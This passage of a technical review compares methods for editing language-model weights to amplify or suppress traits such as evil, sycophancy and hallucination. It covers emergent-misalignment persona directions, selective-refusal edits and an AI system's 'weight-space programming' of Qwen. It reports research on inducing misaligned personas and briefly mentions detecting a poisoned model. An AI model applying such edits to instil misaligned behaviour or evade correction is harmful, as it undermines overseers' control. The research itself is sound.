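| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 0.0 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 63.3 / 68.3 / 76.4 | 95.6 / 65.2 / 60.0 | 90.7 / 67.8 / 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 17.0 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 98.6 / 68.1 / 73.4 | 94.5 / 65.8 / 76.4 | 99.1 / 63.3 / 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 3.6 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 94.6 / 68.2 / 74.5 | 89.6 / 65.9 / 76.0 | 87.1 / 67.9 / 77.4 |
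| Qwen 2.5 7B, evil | 0.0 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 62.0 / 71.8 / 79.5 | 74.5 / 71.8 / 74.3 | 65.6 / 71.8 / 76.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 11.5 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 99.8 / 70.7 / 74.2 | 74.0 / 71.5 / 79.5 | 100.0 / 71.4 / 63.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 4.4 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 89.8 / 71.8 / 77.5 | 60.1 / 71.6 / 78.2 | 91.0 / 71.7 / 63.8 |

On hallucination and sycophancy, the constructed edit scored above both trained methods or within about a point of the better one. On evil, it fell well behind in Llama and somewhat behind in Qwen. Coherence for its evil edits was 70.6 and 70.9, just above the cutoff, even though the sweep included stronger settings, so the edit probably made the text incoherent before it could express the trait fully. The same construction scored 84.0 on evil in Gemma 4 E2B and 68.5 in Ministral 3 14B, but Perin and colleagues trained no deltas for those models.

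The constructed edit kept more MMLU accuracy than both trained methods in five of the six rows, although its margin over the better trained method was about half a point or less in four of them. On GSM8K, it beat both in only two rows. It lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 3.8 for task vectors and 12.4 for contrastive weight steering. Most of the task vectors' loss came from the evil run in Llama. Without that row, task vectors lost an average of 1.1 points and the constructed edit lost 2.2.

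Among training-free methods, the constructed edit was clearly ahead on evil. In Llama, activation steering reached 14.1 and Steer2Edit reached 26.7. To find out why the constructed edit outperformed activation steering, Perin and colleagues applied both at the same layer over a range of strengths. The weight edit still preserved more MMLU accuracy for a given trait score, which they attribute to intervening in the weights. Heyman and Vandeputte's findings suggest a more specific explanation, that the weight edit's strength varies between tokens, but neither team has tested it.

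### Suppressing and combining traits

Perin and colleagues reversed the sign of each edit to suppress a trait, and prompted the model to show the trait anyway. The average trait score over the two models and three traits was 83.3 without an edit, 3.4 with the constructed edit, 5.9 with contrastive weight steering and 22.6 with task vectors.

The constructed edits barely reduced GSM8K accuracy, except for the hallucination edit in Qwen, which lowered it by 5.9 points. Contrastive weight steering was far less reliable, reducing accuracy to 0.3% in one case and 15.7% in another. However, Perin and colleagues reused the strengths they had chosen for amplifying traits, which may be too high for suppressing them. A weaker setting might have suppressed the trait without destroying the model's ability to do math.

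Adding all three constructed suppression edits to Llama left every trait score below 2 and GSM8K accuracy at 79.2%, slightly above the original model's. Combining the task vectors left hallucination at 44.7 and reduced GSM8K accuracy to 32.9%. Contrastive weight steering brought every trait score below 6 but reduced GSM8K accuracy to 1.5%. In Qwen, the constructed combination suppressed the traits almost completely but reduced GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 69.6%, while the task vectors kept accuracy at 74.0% but left hallucination at 31.8.

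The single edits also suppressed traits they weren't meant to target. In Qwen, the hallucination edit alone lowered evil from 69.9 to 0.02 and sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6. In Llama, it lowered evil from 95.4 to 26.2. Perhaps the edit works partly by making the model less likely to follow any instruction to behave badly, since the examples behind each steering vector come from such instructions. If so, suppressing several traits together is weaker evidence that separate trait edits combine cleanly. Combining traits that don't conflict with the model's usual conduct, such as humor and optimism, would be a more informative test. Perin and colleagues successfully amplified each of those traits but did not combine them.

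### Questions unlike the examples

The edits have smaller effects on multiple-choice tests that differ from the examples. In Llama, amplifying evil lowered accuracy on Moral Stories, a test of moral judgment, from 50.1% to 45.7%, and suppressing it raised accuracy to 55.5%. The hallucination and sycophancy edits moved most scores by two to four points in the expected direction. Of 12 measurements, 11 moved as expected. In Qwen, amplifying hallucination had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy on TruthfulQA from 48.0% to 28.3%, but neither sycophancy edit worked on political questions.

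The evil edit took Llama from 0 to 63 in free conversation, the main benchmark, but changed its moral judgments by only four points. The two scales aren't comparable, but the edit may have changed how the model speaks more than what it chooses. Fierro and Roger observed this weakness in activation steering, and their trained edits had the advantage there. Perin and colleagues did not run the trained deltas on these tests, so they don't show that the constructed edit generalizes as well as a trained one.

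### How strong were the trained baselines?

The task vectors probably needed a strength search. Perin and colleagues tried 11 strengths for contrastive weight steering but describe no such search for task vectors, which suggests they used the fine-tuned model as it was. In Qwen, the hallucination task vector scored only 74.0 for the trait, with a coherence of 92.7 and higher GSM8K accuracy than the original model. A larger multiple of the same vector might have expressed the trait more strongly and still stayed above the coherence cutoff.

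The problem with contrastive weight steering is instead that its two fine-tunes differ too little. Each ran for at most 100 steps at a low learning rate, about one pass through the examples, so the best multipliers for the difference were 4 to 6 in Llama and 10 to 18 in Qwen. Multiplying the difference also multiplies any random variation between the two runs. Longer training and a smaller multiplier might have avoided the collapses on GSM8K.

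On hallucination in Llama, the constructed edit scored four points higher on the trait than the task vector, but its coherence was lower (73.9 versus 89.4). The task vector might score higher if the two were compared at equal coherence.

The constructed edit also benefited from its borrowed layer ranges, and Perin and colleagues' tests show that the location of an edit matters. Editing the MLP write matrices expressed the traits less strongly and damaged coherence more than editing attention matrices, and editing both did not consistently improve on editing attention alone. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports a similar pattern for activation steering in the same two models. Steering a few selected attention heads worked best in most tests, and coherence fell fastest when steering was applied after the MLP.

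Without a good choice of matrices, layers and strength, the formula would probably not have produced these scores.

### Restricting where training can write

Researchers can also use measurements to choose which weights to train. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, did this to make models refuse one category of harmful request without refusing harmless ones. They ran each model on harmful requests followed by the opening of either a refusal or a helpful answer, then used gradients to estimate how much each MLP output channel contributed to the difference in the next prediction. They kept the top 15–20% of the channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights, and trained two opposite fine-tunes that could change only those weights. The edit is the difference between the two fine-tunes, multiplied by a strength.

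Llama 3.1 8B with the restricted edit refused 83.6% of requests about crime and 2.6% of harmless requests. With unrestricted contrastive weight steering applied to all the MLP write matrices, it refused 86.0% of the crime requests and 15.4% of the harmless ones. The original model refused 42.2% and 1.2%.

The restricted version's advantage was not consistent. Across five categories in Llama and five in Gemma 3 4B, the unrestricted version refused fewer harmless requests in four of the ten cases. The two versions were also trained differently. The unrestricted version used LoRA for 25 epochs, while the restricted version trained the selected weights directly for eight.

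Kasliwal and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training the lowest-ranked channels with otherwise identical settings. Average refusal of harmful requests fell from 65.0% to 44.7% in Llama, so the choice of channels mattered there, but only from 69.0% to 65.4% in Gemma. As with causal tracing and ROME, measuring where a behavior occurs is only sometimes a good guide to where to edit the weights.

Their results also show how much a baseline's performance can depend on its strength. Their main comparison applies contrastive weight steering to all linear layers in Gemma at a strength of 1.5, where the model refused 99.0% of harmful sexual requests but also 32.2% of harmless requests. With the same delta at a strength of 1.0, it refused 83.0% and 3.6%, compared with 74.2% and 3.2% for the restricted edit. Most of the refusals of harmless requests at 1.5 were therefore due to the strength rather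 than to unrestricted training.

Subtracting an opposite fine-tune mattered more than the restriction did. When Kasliwal and colleagues trained models on refusals without this subtraction, the models refused 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless requests. A single trained delta can therefore be a worse edit than the difference between two, even though both come from gradient descent.

### Traits that a prompt can already produce

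All these persona edits use examples produced by prompting a model, so the model has to show the trait when instructed before anyone can average its activations or train on its responses. Both the constructed edit and the trained deltas it is compared with make a prompt's effect permanent. Their similar scores are therefore evidence about traits the model can already express, and provide little evidence about skills that no prompt elicits.

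Character traits may be easier to produce with a measured direction than other behaviors that prompts can produce. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) measured steering vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B and added them at one layer. The table gives the average score for the intended behavior.

| Type of behavior | Steering vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
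| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on general dispositions but did much worse when the model needed specific knowledge. Imitating Marie Curie, for example, requires different facts for different questions, and one constant vector can't supply them. Steering also reduced average coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

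The distance between the positive and negative examples for a behavior did not predict how well its vector would work (a correlation of −0.05). This makes it hard to replace the usual strength sweep with a calculation. Bas and Novak used the same layer for every behavior, and knowledge-heavy behaviors might respond better to steering at a different layer or at several. None of these studies tested a constructed weight edit on those behaviors.

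## Can an edit be derived from the directions that the output layer or a probe reads?

The persona edits started from examples of a behavior. Another approach starts from a readout, a number that the model computes, and works out which weights would change it. If the readout is the score of an output token, the unembedding contains a direction to edit, so a researcher can calculate the edit without running the model. If it comes from a middle layer, the researcher has to trace its direction back to the weights that affect the readout. In one careful experiment that skipped this step, three weight edits failed to remove a misaligned persona.

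### Changing a score at the output layer

A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding row with the final stream vector h, so the simplest edit changes that row. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) derives the effect of this edit for image classifiers, whose last layer has one row per class. Adding a matrix D to that layer changes the score gap between a target class c and a rival class r by exactly (D_c − D_r)ᵀh, where D_c and D_r are the rows of D for c and r.

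The formula is exact, but whether an edit improves recognition depends on h. In the paper's example, the target's score is h₁ and the rival's is h₂ + 1. Adding (1, −2) to the target's row makes its score 2h₁ − 2h₂. At h = (0.75, 0), the target's score rises from 0.75 to 1.5 and overtakes the rival's score of 1. At h = (3, 1.8), it falls from 3 to 2.4, below the rival's 2.8. No rule based only on the weights can therefore guarantee an improvement, although a simple rule based on the target's strongest weights was right about all 300 edits evaluated in the paper.

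### Removing a token direction from every layer

Ruscio and Thompson leave the unembedding alone and edit the matrices that write to the stream. They take the unembedding rows for a set of target tokens, rescale each row to length one and compute a weighted average, or centroid. They then rescale the centroid to a unit vector u and partly project it out of every attention and MLP write matrix:

```
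W  →  W − α uuᵀW     with α = 0.5
```

The edit halves what each block contributes along u but leaves the token's embedding unchanged, so the final stream's total along u nearly halves. If the embedding contributes 1 along u and three blocks contribute 4, −1 and 6, the total falls from 10 to 5.5. The real total will differ somewhat, because the edit also changes the input to later blocks.

Ruscio and Thompson tested the edit on 1,778 Wikipedia prompts about capitals, continents and chemical elements. In two base models, it lowered the targets' log-probability by 3.01 and 3.43 nats, which divides their probability by about 20 and 31. In six of eight models further trained on instructions or preferences, the drop was 1.94 to 2.81 nats, or a factor of about 7 to 17. Perplexity on unrelated text rose by at most 11%.

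Edits using random unit directions changed the targets by no more than 0.02 nats on average, but they may have been much smaller than the real edit. Ruscio and Thompson matched the edit sizes only in Pythia-410M, a small open model, using 60 prompts. The table gives ranges over four versions of that model. The "strongest output directions" are the 50 directions in the stream along which the unembedding changes token scores most.

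| Direction removed | Change in target log-probability (nats) | Perplexity on other text, relative to the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Full centroid | −3.78 to −4.06 | 1.31 to 1.65 |
| Its part inside the strongest output directions | −3.00 to −3.63 | 1.93 to 3.03 |
| Its part outside them | −1.33 to −1.54 | 1.00 |
| Random direction, same edit size | −0.02 to −0.03 | 1.00 to 1.01 |

The effect therefore comes from the chosen direction, not the size of the edit. Almost all the damage comes from the part of the centroid inside the strongest output directions, probably because many other tokens depend on those directions. That part does more damage than the full centroid because Ruscio and Thompson rescaled each part to length one before removing it. In this model, removing the part outside those directions gives a weaker edit with no measurable damage. Halving α for the full centroid still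 lowered the targets by 1.6 to 1.7 nats, but perplexity rose by 7% to 17%.

The edit failed in OLMo-2-7B after preference training, changing the targets by only 0.03 nats. It had a weak effect in a Mistral model, where the targets fell by 0.92 nats. Mistral's vocabulary has single tokens for only 19 of the 32 targets, and removing the direction of one such token at a time lowered that token by 1.5 to 5.4 nats. Missing tokens can't explain the failure in OLMo, whose vocabulary covers all the targets. The edit also had little effect in two other Mistral models, both trained on preferences. Ruscio and Thompson considered whether training had spread its changes to the unembedding over too many directions, but the edit had an effect of 1.94 nats in a Tulu model whose changes were spread even more widely, so the failure in OLMo remains unexplained.

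Even when it works, this edit is much less specific than ROME. It makes a word less likely wherever the model would have written it, so it can't get the model to place the Space Needle in Paris while leaving other uses of "Seattle" alone. Ruscio and Thompson measured only probabilities, so their results don't show what the edited models would write instead.

A concept can also come from the token embeddings, which enter the residual stream before any write matrix acts. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested how much this matters when erasing knowledge of topics such as Harry Potter. In Llama 3.1 8B, projecting concept directions out of the MLP weights left accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concept at 43.8%, where guessing would give 25%. When they also removed concept features from the embeddings of related tokens, accuracy fell to 29.1%,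 while accuracy on similar topics rose slightly, from 75.1% to 76.4%. After retraining on text about the concept, accuracy recovered to only 35%, compared with 70–76% for earlier methods.

### A persona in the middle layers

A disposition such as recklessness has no row in the unembedding, so researchers have to measure its direction inside the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. All the measurements come from one 48-layer model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

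Nadaf ran the original model on the same response twice, once with a system prompt that described the author as reckless and once with one that described the author as careful. Nadaf then derived up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 from the differences in the residual stream. Because the response was identical both times, the differences can't come from its wording.

These directions had large effects on behavior when Nadaf intervened in the activations. The table gives the percentage of answers that a second model judged both misaligned and coherent.

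| Intervention | No intervention | Persona directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Remove while a fine-tuned model answers | 27.9 | 17.7 | 28.2 |
| Add to the original model, at the strongest coherent dose | 0.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |

Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad financial advice it was trained on. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to adopt a bad character at all, not only its tendency to generalize from one. Adding the directions made a model misaligned without any fine-tuning, which is clearer evidence that they affect behavior.

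### Three weight edits that failed

Nadaf then tried the same thing in the weights, with three edits that apply directions measured in the stream to the output side of the write matrices. Each edit applies the projection W → W − UUᵀW, where the columns of U are the measured directions, either to the write matrices themselves or to a trained delta. Nadaf scored the edits by how much more probable a misaligned answer was than an aligned one under the model, without sampling new answers from it.

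The first edit was meant to remove misalignment from the original model while preserving its ability to write bad characters in fiction. Nadaf measured a direction for each, subtracted the part of the misalignment direction that it shared with fiction, and projected the rest out of the attention and MLP write matrices at the three layers, six matrices in total. The misalignment score fell by 0.23, but the fiction score, which the edit was supposed to preserve, fell twice as much, by 0.46. Projecting out the misalignment direction without the subtraction lowered the misalignment score by 0.42, so copying a direction had some effect.

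The second edit started from already misaligned models and removed the persona directions from their trained deltas, in every write matrix that the fine-tuning had changed. This removed only 0.3% of the delta. A delta pointing in random directions would have about 0.23% of its squared size in the 12 persona directions, because the stream has 5,120 dimensions. The trained delta therefore hardly used the persona directions. The edit did not clearly reduce broad misalignment more than it reduced the narrow bad advice in any of the three models.

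For the third edit, Nadaf projected all 12 directions out of the same six matrices in the original model, then measured the persona again with the reckless and careful prompts. This gave almost the same directions as before, with about 97% of the result inside the subspace that the edit had removed. The directions had re-formed in the activations rather than in the weights, since the model had not trained in between.

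Nadaf also added the persona direction to the edited model's activations in increasing doses. The misalignment score first passed a set threshold at a dose of 0.15 in both the edited and unedited models, but then rose about 21% more steeply in the edited one.

Training didn't depend on the copied directions either. When Nadaf blocked fine-tuning from changing the write matrices along those directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block.

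### Why a copied direction can miss

The persona directions describe the stream at the layer where Nadaf measured them. Copying one into an earlier write matrix assumes that the layers in between leave it unchanged. *U-Space* (2026) describes the same assumption in the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that each layer may instead store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation.

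We can derive the correct direction with the chain rule. Let y = Wa be a write matrix's output at one token, let h be the stream at the later layer, and let r = uᵀh be the readout. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of h with respect to y, so a small change in y changes h by J times that change. A small weight change ΔW alters y by ΔW a and therefore alters the readout by

```
Δr  ≈  uᵀJ ΔW a  =  (Jᵀu)ᵀ ΔW a
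```

What matters is how far the output moves along Jᵀu, not along u. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) calls this the pullback of u, meaning the transpose of a linear map applied to an output direction. Taking one more step back, from the output to the weights, gives the readout's gradient:

```
∇_W r  =  (Jᵀu) aᵀ
```

This is a rank-one matrix with Jᵀu as its output direction and the incoming activation a as its input direction. It has the same form as the training gradient δaᵀ, but Jᵀu, computed from the chosen readout, replaces the error signal δ.

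Suppose the later layers swap the stream's two coordinates and the readout is the first coordinate after the swap:

```
J = [ 0  1 ]      u = (1, 0)      Jᵀu = (0, 1)
    [ 1  0 ]
```

If the write matrix outputs (3, 5), the two possible projection edits have the following effects.

| Direction removed | Output of the write matrix | After the later layers | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 5) | (5, 3) | 5 |
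| Copied direction, (1, 0) | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | 5 |
| Pulled-back direction, (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |

Erasing the pulled-back direction removes the readout completely, while erasing the copied direction leaves the readout unchanged and deletes a number that some other computation may use.

A full swap is an extreme case, because skip connections carry much of the stream forward unchanged. A milder Jacobian might keep both coordinates and add twice the second to the first, so that r = y₁ + 2y₂. The output (3, 5) then gives a readout of 13. Removing the copied direction u = (1, 0) from the output reduces the readout to 10, while removing the pulled-back direction Jᵀu = (1, 2) changes the output to (0.4, −0.2) and the readout to zero. In general, for small edits with the same size and input side, the copied direction moves the readout by cos(u, Jᵀu) times as much as the pulled-back one.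 This cosine is 0 for the swap and about 0.45 for the milder case.

### What the failed edits leave open

The Jacobian may explain Nadaf's results, but a simpler explanation is that the edits changed too few matrices. Counting layers from zero, the stream after layer 18 contains the token embedding plus the outputs of 38 write matrices, and the first and third edits changed only two of those matrices. The unchanged matrices could supply the persona component directly, even if no layer rotated anything. Ruscio and Thompson avoided this problem by editing every layer, which may be why a copied direction worked for them.

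Removing the persona directions from every write matrix up to layer 30, and from the token embeddings, would help separate the two explanations. The residual stream could then have no component along those directions, whatever the Jacobian was. Nadaf did not run this test.

The second edit covered every layer, but it removed only the changes that training had made to the write matrices. The fine-tunes had also changed matrices that read from the stream. A changed read matrix can send different input to an unchanged write matrix, which may then write more along the persona directions. Subtracting those directions from the trained delta can't prevent this. The pullback would include such routes, because the readout has a gradient for every earlier matrix, including the read matrices.

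The dose test in the third edit is weaker evidence than the re-formed directions. Adding a direction straight to the stream bypasses the matrices that would normally write it, and the layers that read it afterward were largely unchanged. The dose might therefore stay the same even if an edit stopped the model from producing the persona on its own. The 97% figure is also limited because it compares only directions, so a much weaker persona signal along the same directions would give the same percentage.

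Nadaf acknowledges that all three edits use the same basis, the copied directions, and that the results don't rule out weight edits in general. The deltas of the misaligned models were concentrated in a different shared subspace, which no one has tried removing after training. Nadaf also writes out the gradient of the persona readout and notes that it "has never been built".

### Building the pullback

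Building this edit would take one backward pass per prompt. A researcher would run the model up to the chosen layer, compute uᵀh and backpropagate that number instead of a training loss. This gives a derivative for every earlier weight without calculating the full Jacobian. The researcher would then average the gradients over many prompts and choose a step size. Nadaf calculated weight gradients of the misalignment score to study the first step of fine-tuning, but did not use them as an edit.

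The Jacobian lens is a related method that already exists for activations. As *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes it, the lens averages the Jacobian from a given layer to the last one over many texts and pairs of token positions. A token's unembedding row is first adjusted for the final normalization layer, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Multiplying the transpose of this average by the adjusted row then gives the direction that raises the token's score most at the given layer. *MicroLens* (2026), a tool for inspecting and changing activations, lets users choose between this direction and the raw unembedding row.

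*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the averaged direction has the steepest average first-order effect. It may work poorly for individual inputs, because opposite directions from different contexts cancel in the average, as opposite shifts do in a thought vector. The weight gradient avoids some of this cancellation because it pairs each Jᵀu with the activation a from the same input.

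However, the gradient is reliable only for small changes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the Jacobian as the best local linear approximation of the later layers and analyzes the bias from using it more broadly. An edit large enough to remove a disposition may therefore need several smaller steps, each with a new gradient, which would make it training on the readout.

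Directions found with the Jacobian lens don't always change behavior either. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) recounts that adding or removing them has strong effects in the middle layers of a standard transformer. But *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a paper on attaching image inputs to language models, reports that in its Qwen-based models the directions could be used to read what the model represented, but intervening with them did not change its output at any strength. Calculating separate directions for each image or position did not help.

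In Nadaf's activation experiments, removing the persona directions while a misaligned model answered reduced misalignment by only 36%. A pullback edit that perfectly reproduced this removal would presumably have a similar effect. Preventing the misalignment might work better, but fine-tuning could undo a weight edit made beforehand, whereas Nadaf's activation intervention stayed active throughout fine-tuning.

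The closest edit that researchers have built uses a readout from a second model. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B to describe what each of thousands of trained deltas changed when added to the copy's weights. To make an edit, they write a description of the desired behavior and compute the gradient of the description's log-probability with respect to the copy's weights. The copy and the original have the same weight layout, so they can use this gradient to edit the original.

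The edits had modest effects in the intended directions. Using the gradient to choose 0.5% of weight rows to delete raised refusals of harmful requests from 57.9% to 64.1%, while choosing rows for the opposite goal lowered refusals to 55.4%. Another edit raised the model's score on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, from 41.7% to 44.6% without any examples from the test's task. However, even with 100 attempts for each new delta, the copy correctly described only 16% of behaviors and 2% of facts. Its gradient was still useful, but Chen and colleagues had to train a whole model to get it, whereas measuring a persona direction requires only forward passes.

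## Can a language model write an edit by inspecting another model's weights?

In the edits described so far, a researcher chose what to measure and which formula to use. In weight-space programming, a language model makes these choices and writes the new weights itself. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT, introduced the term on November 2, 2026. In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at math. Qwen often gets stuck repeating the same few lines of reasoning, a fault its documentation mentions. Astra changed about 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

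Astra found the direction of this edit with a simple average but chose its location and strength mostly by trial and error.

### How the edit stops the loops

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. The loop direction u is the difference between Qwen's mean activations on the two kinds of text at one layer, normalized.

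Each column w_j of an MLP's write matrix is the vector that one neuron adds to the stream, in proportion to the neuron's activation h_j. The number uᵀw_j therefore measures how much the neuron pushes the model toward looping when it is active. Astra changed columns with the formula

```
w_j  →  w_j − α (uᵀw_j) u
```

With α = 1 in every column, this is the ordinary projection edit. A larger α reverses the component along u, so with α = 6, a column that wrote 1 along u now writes −5. Astra's final edit used α = 6 on only the 64 columns in each of layers 15 and 19 that wrote most along u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 131,072 weights.

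A two-neuron example shows why editing a few columns can work better than editing all of them. Suppose the neurons' columns have components 1 and 0.5 along u, and looping text mostly activates the first neuron. The table gives the total that the matrix writes along u.

| Edit | Looping token, h = (2, 1) | Ordinary token, h = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both columns, α = 1 | 0 | 0 |
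| Both columns, α = 3 | −5 | −2 |
| First column only, α = 6 | −9.5 | 1 |

The last edit pushes the looping token furthest from u and leaves the ordinary token unchanged. It is the rank-one edit λukᵀ, where λ = −6 and k is Wᵀu with all but the chosen entries set to zero.

In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) therefore classify Astra's edit as activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They improved the edit further by keeping Astra's direction u and training the input side k.

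The edit reduced the share of Qwen's MATH-500 answers that reached the 32,768-token limit from 93.0% to 33.1%. It also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 13.8% to 67.1% and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0% to 62.3%. The same edit helped on all three tests because looping had been hurting performance on each of them.

### How much of the edit was analytic

Takehi and colleagues describe Astra as "natively" editing the weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the phrase covers two different procedures. In some of Takehi and colleagues' experiments, Astra read the raw numbers of a small network with no tools. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model, with a budget of 50 forward passes that could each process a whole batch of problems or texts. The prompt also named looping as a possible problem, as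 Wang and colleagues note, but did not suggest a fix.

Barry reports that Astra took 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours, with 28 forward passes, to choose the columns and the strength. Astra tested candidate edits on fresh batches of GSM8K and MATH training problems, where the original model scored about 9%. Editing every column in the two layers gave scores of 33% with α = 1, 43% with α = 2 and 48% with α = 3. The 64-column version with α = 6 scored 55%. A random direction scored 12.5%, but that edit may have been much smaller.

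Barry replaced the eight-hour search with a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The edit adds (v·h)u to the stream, where v has one number per column. The program looks for the v with the smallest total absolute value that satisfies

```
v·h ≤ −δ      for tokens deep inside a loop
|v·h| ≤ ε     for tokens well before any loop
```

Since no v satisfied every constraint, Barry let the program violate some of them for a penalty. Minimizing absolute values tends to set most entries to exactly zero, so the program determines the columns as well as the amounts. Barry kept the eight strongest columns per layer and solved again. Each solution took about a minute. The table gives percent accuracy on problems Barry did not use for fitting or tuning.

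| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own answers | 16,271 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

The program matched Astra's edit with an eighth as many changed weights. In the last row, a simple repetition detector labeled the tokens, so even the direction did not come from Astra, though the layers still did. Barry tuned the program's settings on 128 problems. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts were a substantially more effective source for the direction than Qwen's real answers. In Barry's version, using the invented texts added about four points on each math test and nothing on IFEval.

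### What the accuracy gain measures

Qwen loops in its thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering. This mode is off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test in which the unedited model, with thinking off and the same token limit, scored 44–52% on MATH-500. Astra's edit therefore made Qwen about as accurate with thinking on as the unedited model was with thinking off. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the math score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

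The original experiment also had no trained edit for comparison. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) supplied one by fine-tuning only the 140 to 139,750 Qwen weights with the largest gradients on the model's own correct answers to training problems. Two to nine minutes of training on one GPU raised accuracy at a 4,096-token limit from 15.4% to 39.0–45.5%, and fifty examples were enough. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised it only to 16.3%.

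Most of the selected weights multiply the most nearly constant input channel in each of the first three layers. If an input coordinate is always close to c, adding a vector d to its column adds about cd to the output at every token. This model has no bias vectors, so the training had in effect created some. Syed confirmed this by showing that adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model's stream matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels.

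Which kind of edit scored higher depended on the token limit. Under the original experiment's settings, Astra's edit scored 52.1% at a limit of 32,768 tokens in Syed's reproduction, while the full-strength trained edits scored about 45.6%. At limits up to 16,000 tokens, the trained edits did better, scoring 39.5% against 6.7% at about 4,000 tokens. Adding the largest trained edit at half strength to Astra's edit raised accuracy at the full limit to 62.2% and halved the number of tokens used. A fixed push in the early layers and an input-dependent push in the middle layers may therefore prevent different loops.

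### Reading and writing weights without running the model

Takehi and colleagues' other experiments come closer to literally inspecting weights. When given the raw weights of small networks, Astra named the games they had learned to play. It also wrote the weights of game-playing networks in a single reply, without tools.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, reproduced both results in a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra's networks for the video game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original post. To rule out memorization, the researchers requested networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, neither of which exists elsewhere. These networks averaged 515, while the network written for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version.

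The networks were compiled programs. Astra's Breakout network used 815 of its 20,486 weights, many of them large enough to make neurons act as on-off switches. Two language models translated it back into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a task with no short program, Astra's attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit scored 82%, and a trained network of the same size scored 97%.

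The models' ability to read weights was similarly limited. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the game for 12 of 12 networks but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. Most of the information is in the input layer, which shows where objects appear on the board. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) displays this layout as a heat map with three lines of code. On three games that Goworek and colleagues invented, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. In 10 of 10 runs, it also picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described the malicious behavior.

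*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* shows more precisely when inspecting weights is not enough. Astra could analyze small networks with its own programs and run each network at most 50 times, but it could not fit anything to the outputs. It solved all 448 tasks where the supplied weights alone determined the right answer, and 514 of 742 where the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra did not have. For repairs, it solved 59 of 59 in the first group and 25 of 79 in the second. For edits, it solved 15 of 15 and 23 of 43. A later version, Astra 6.2, did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks.

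Behavioral edits to language models are usually in the harder group, because the weights alone don't show which activations will occur on real text. The means and covariances of the activations supply that information, and many constructed edits begin with forward passes to measure them.

### Repairs under a limited budget

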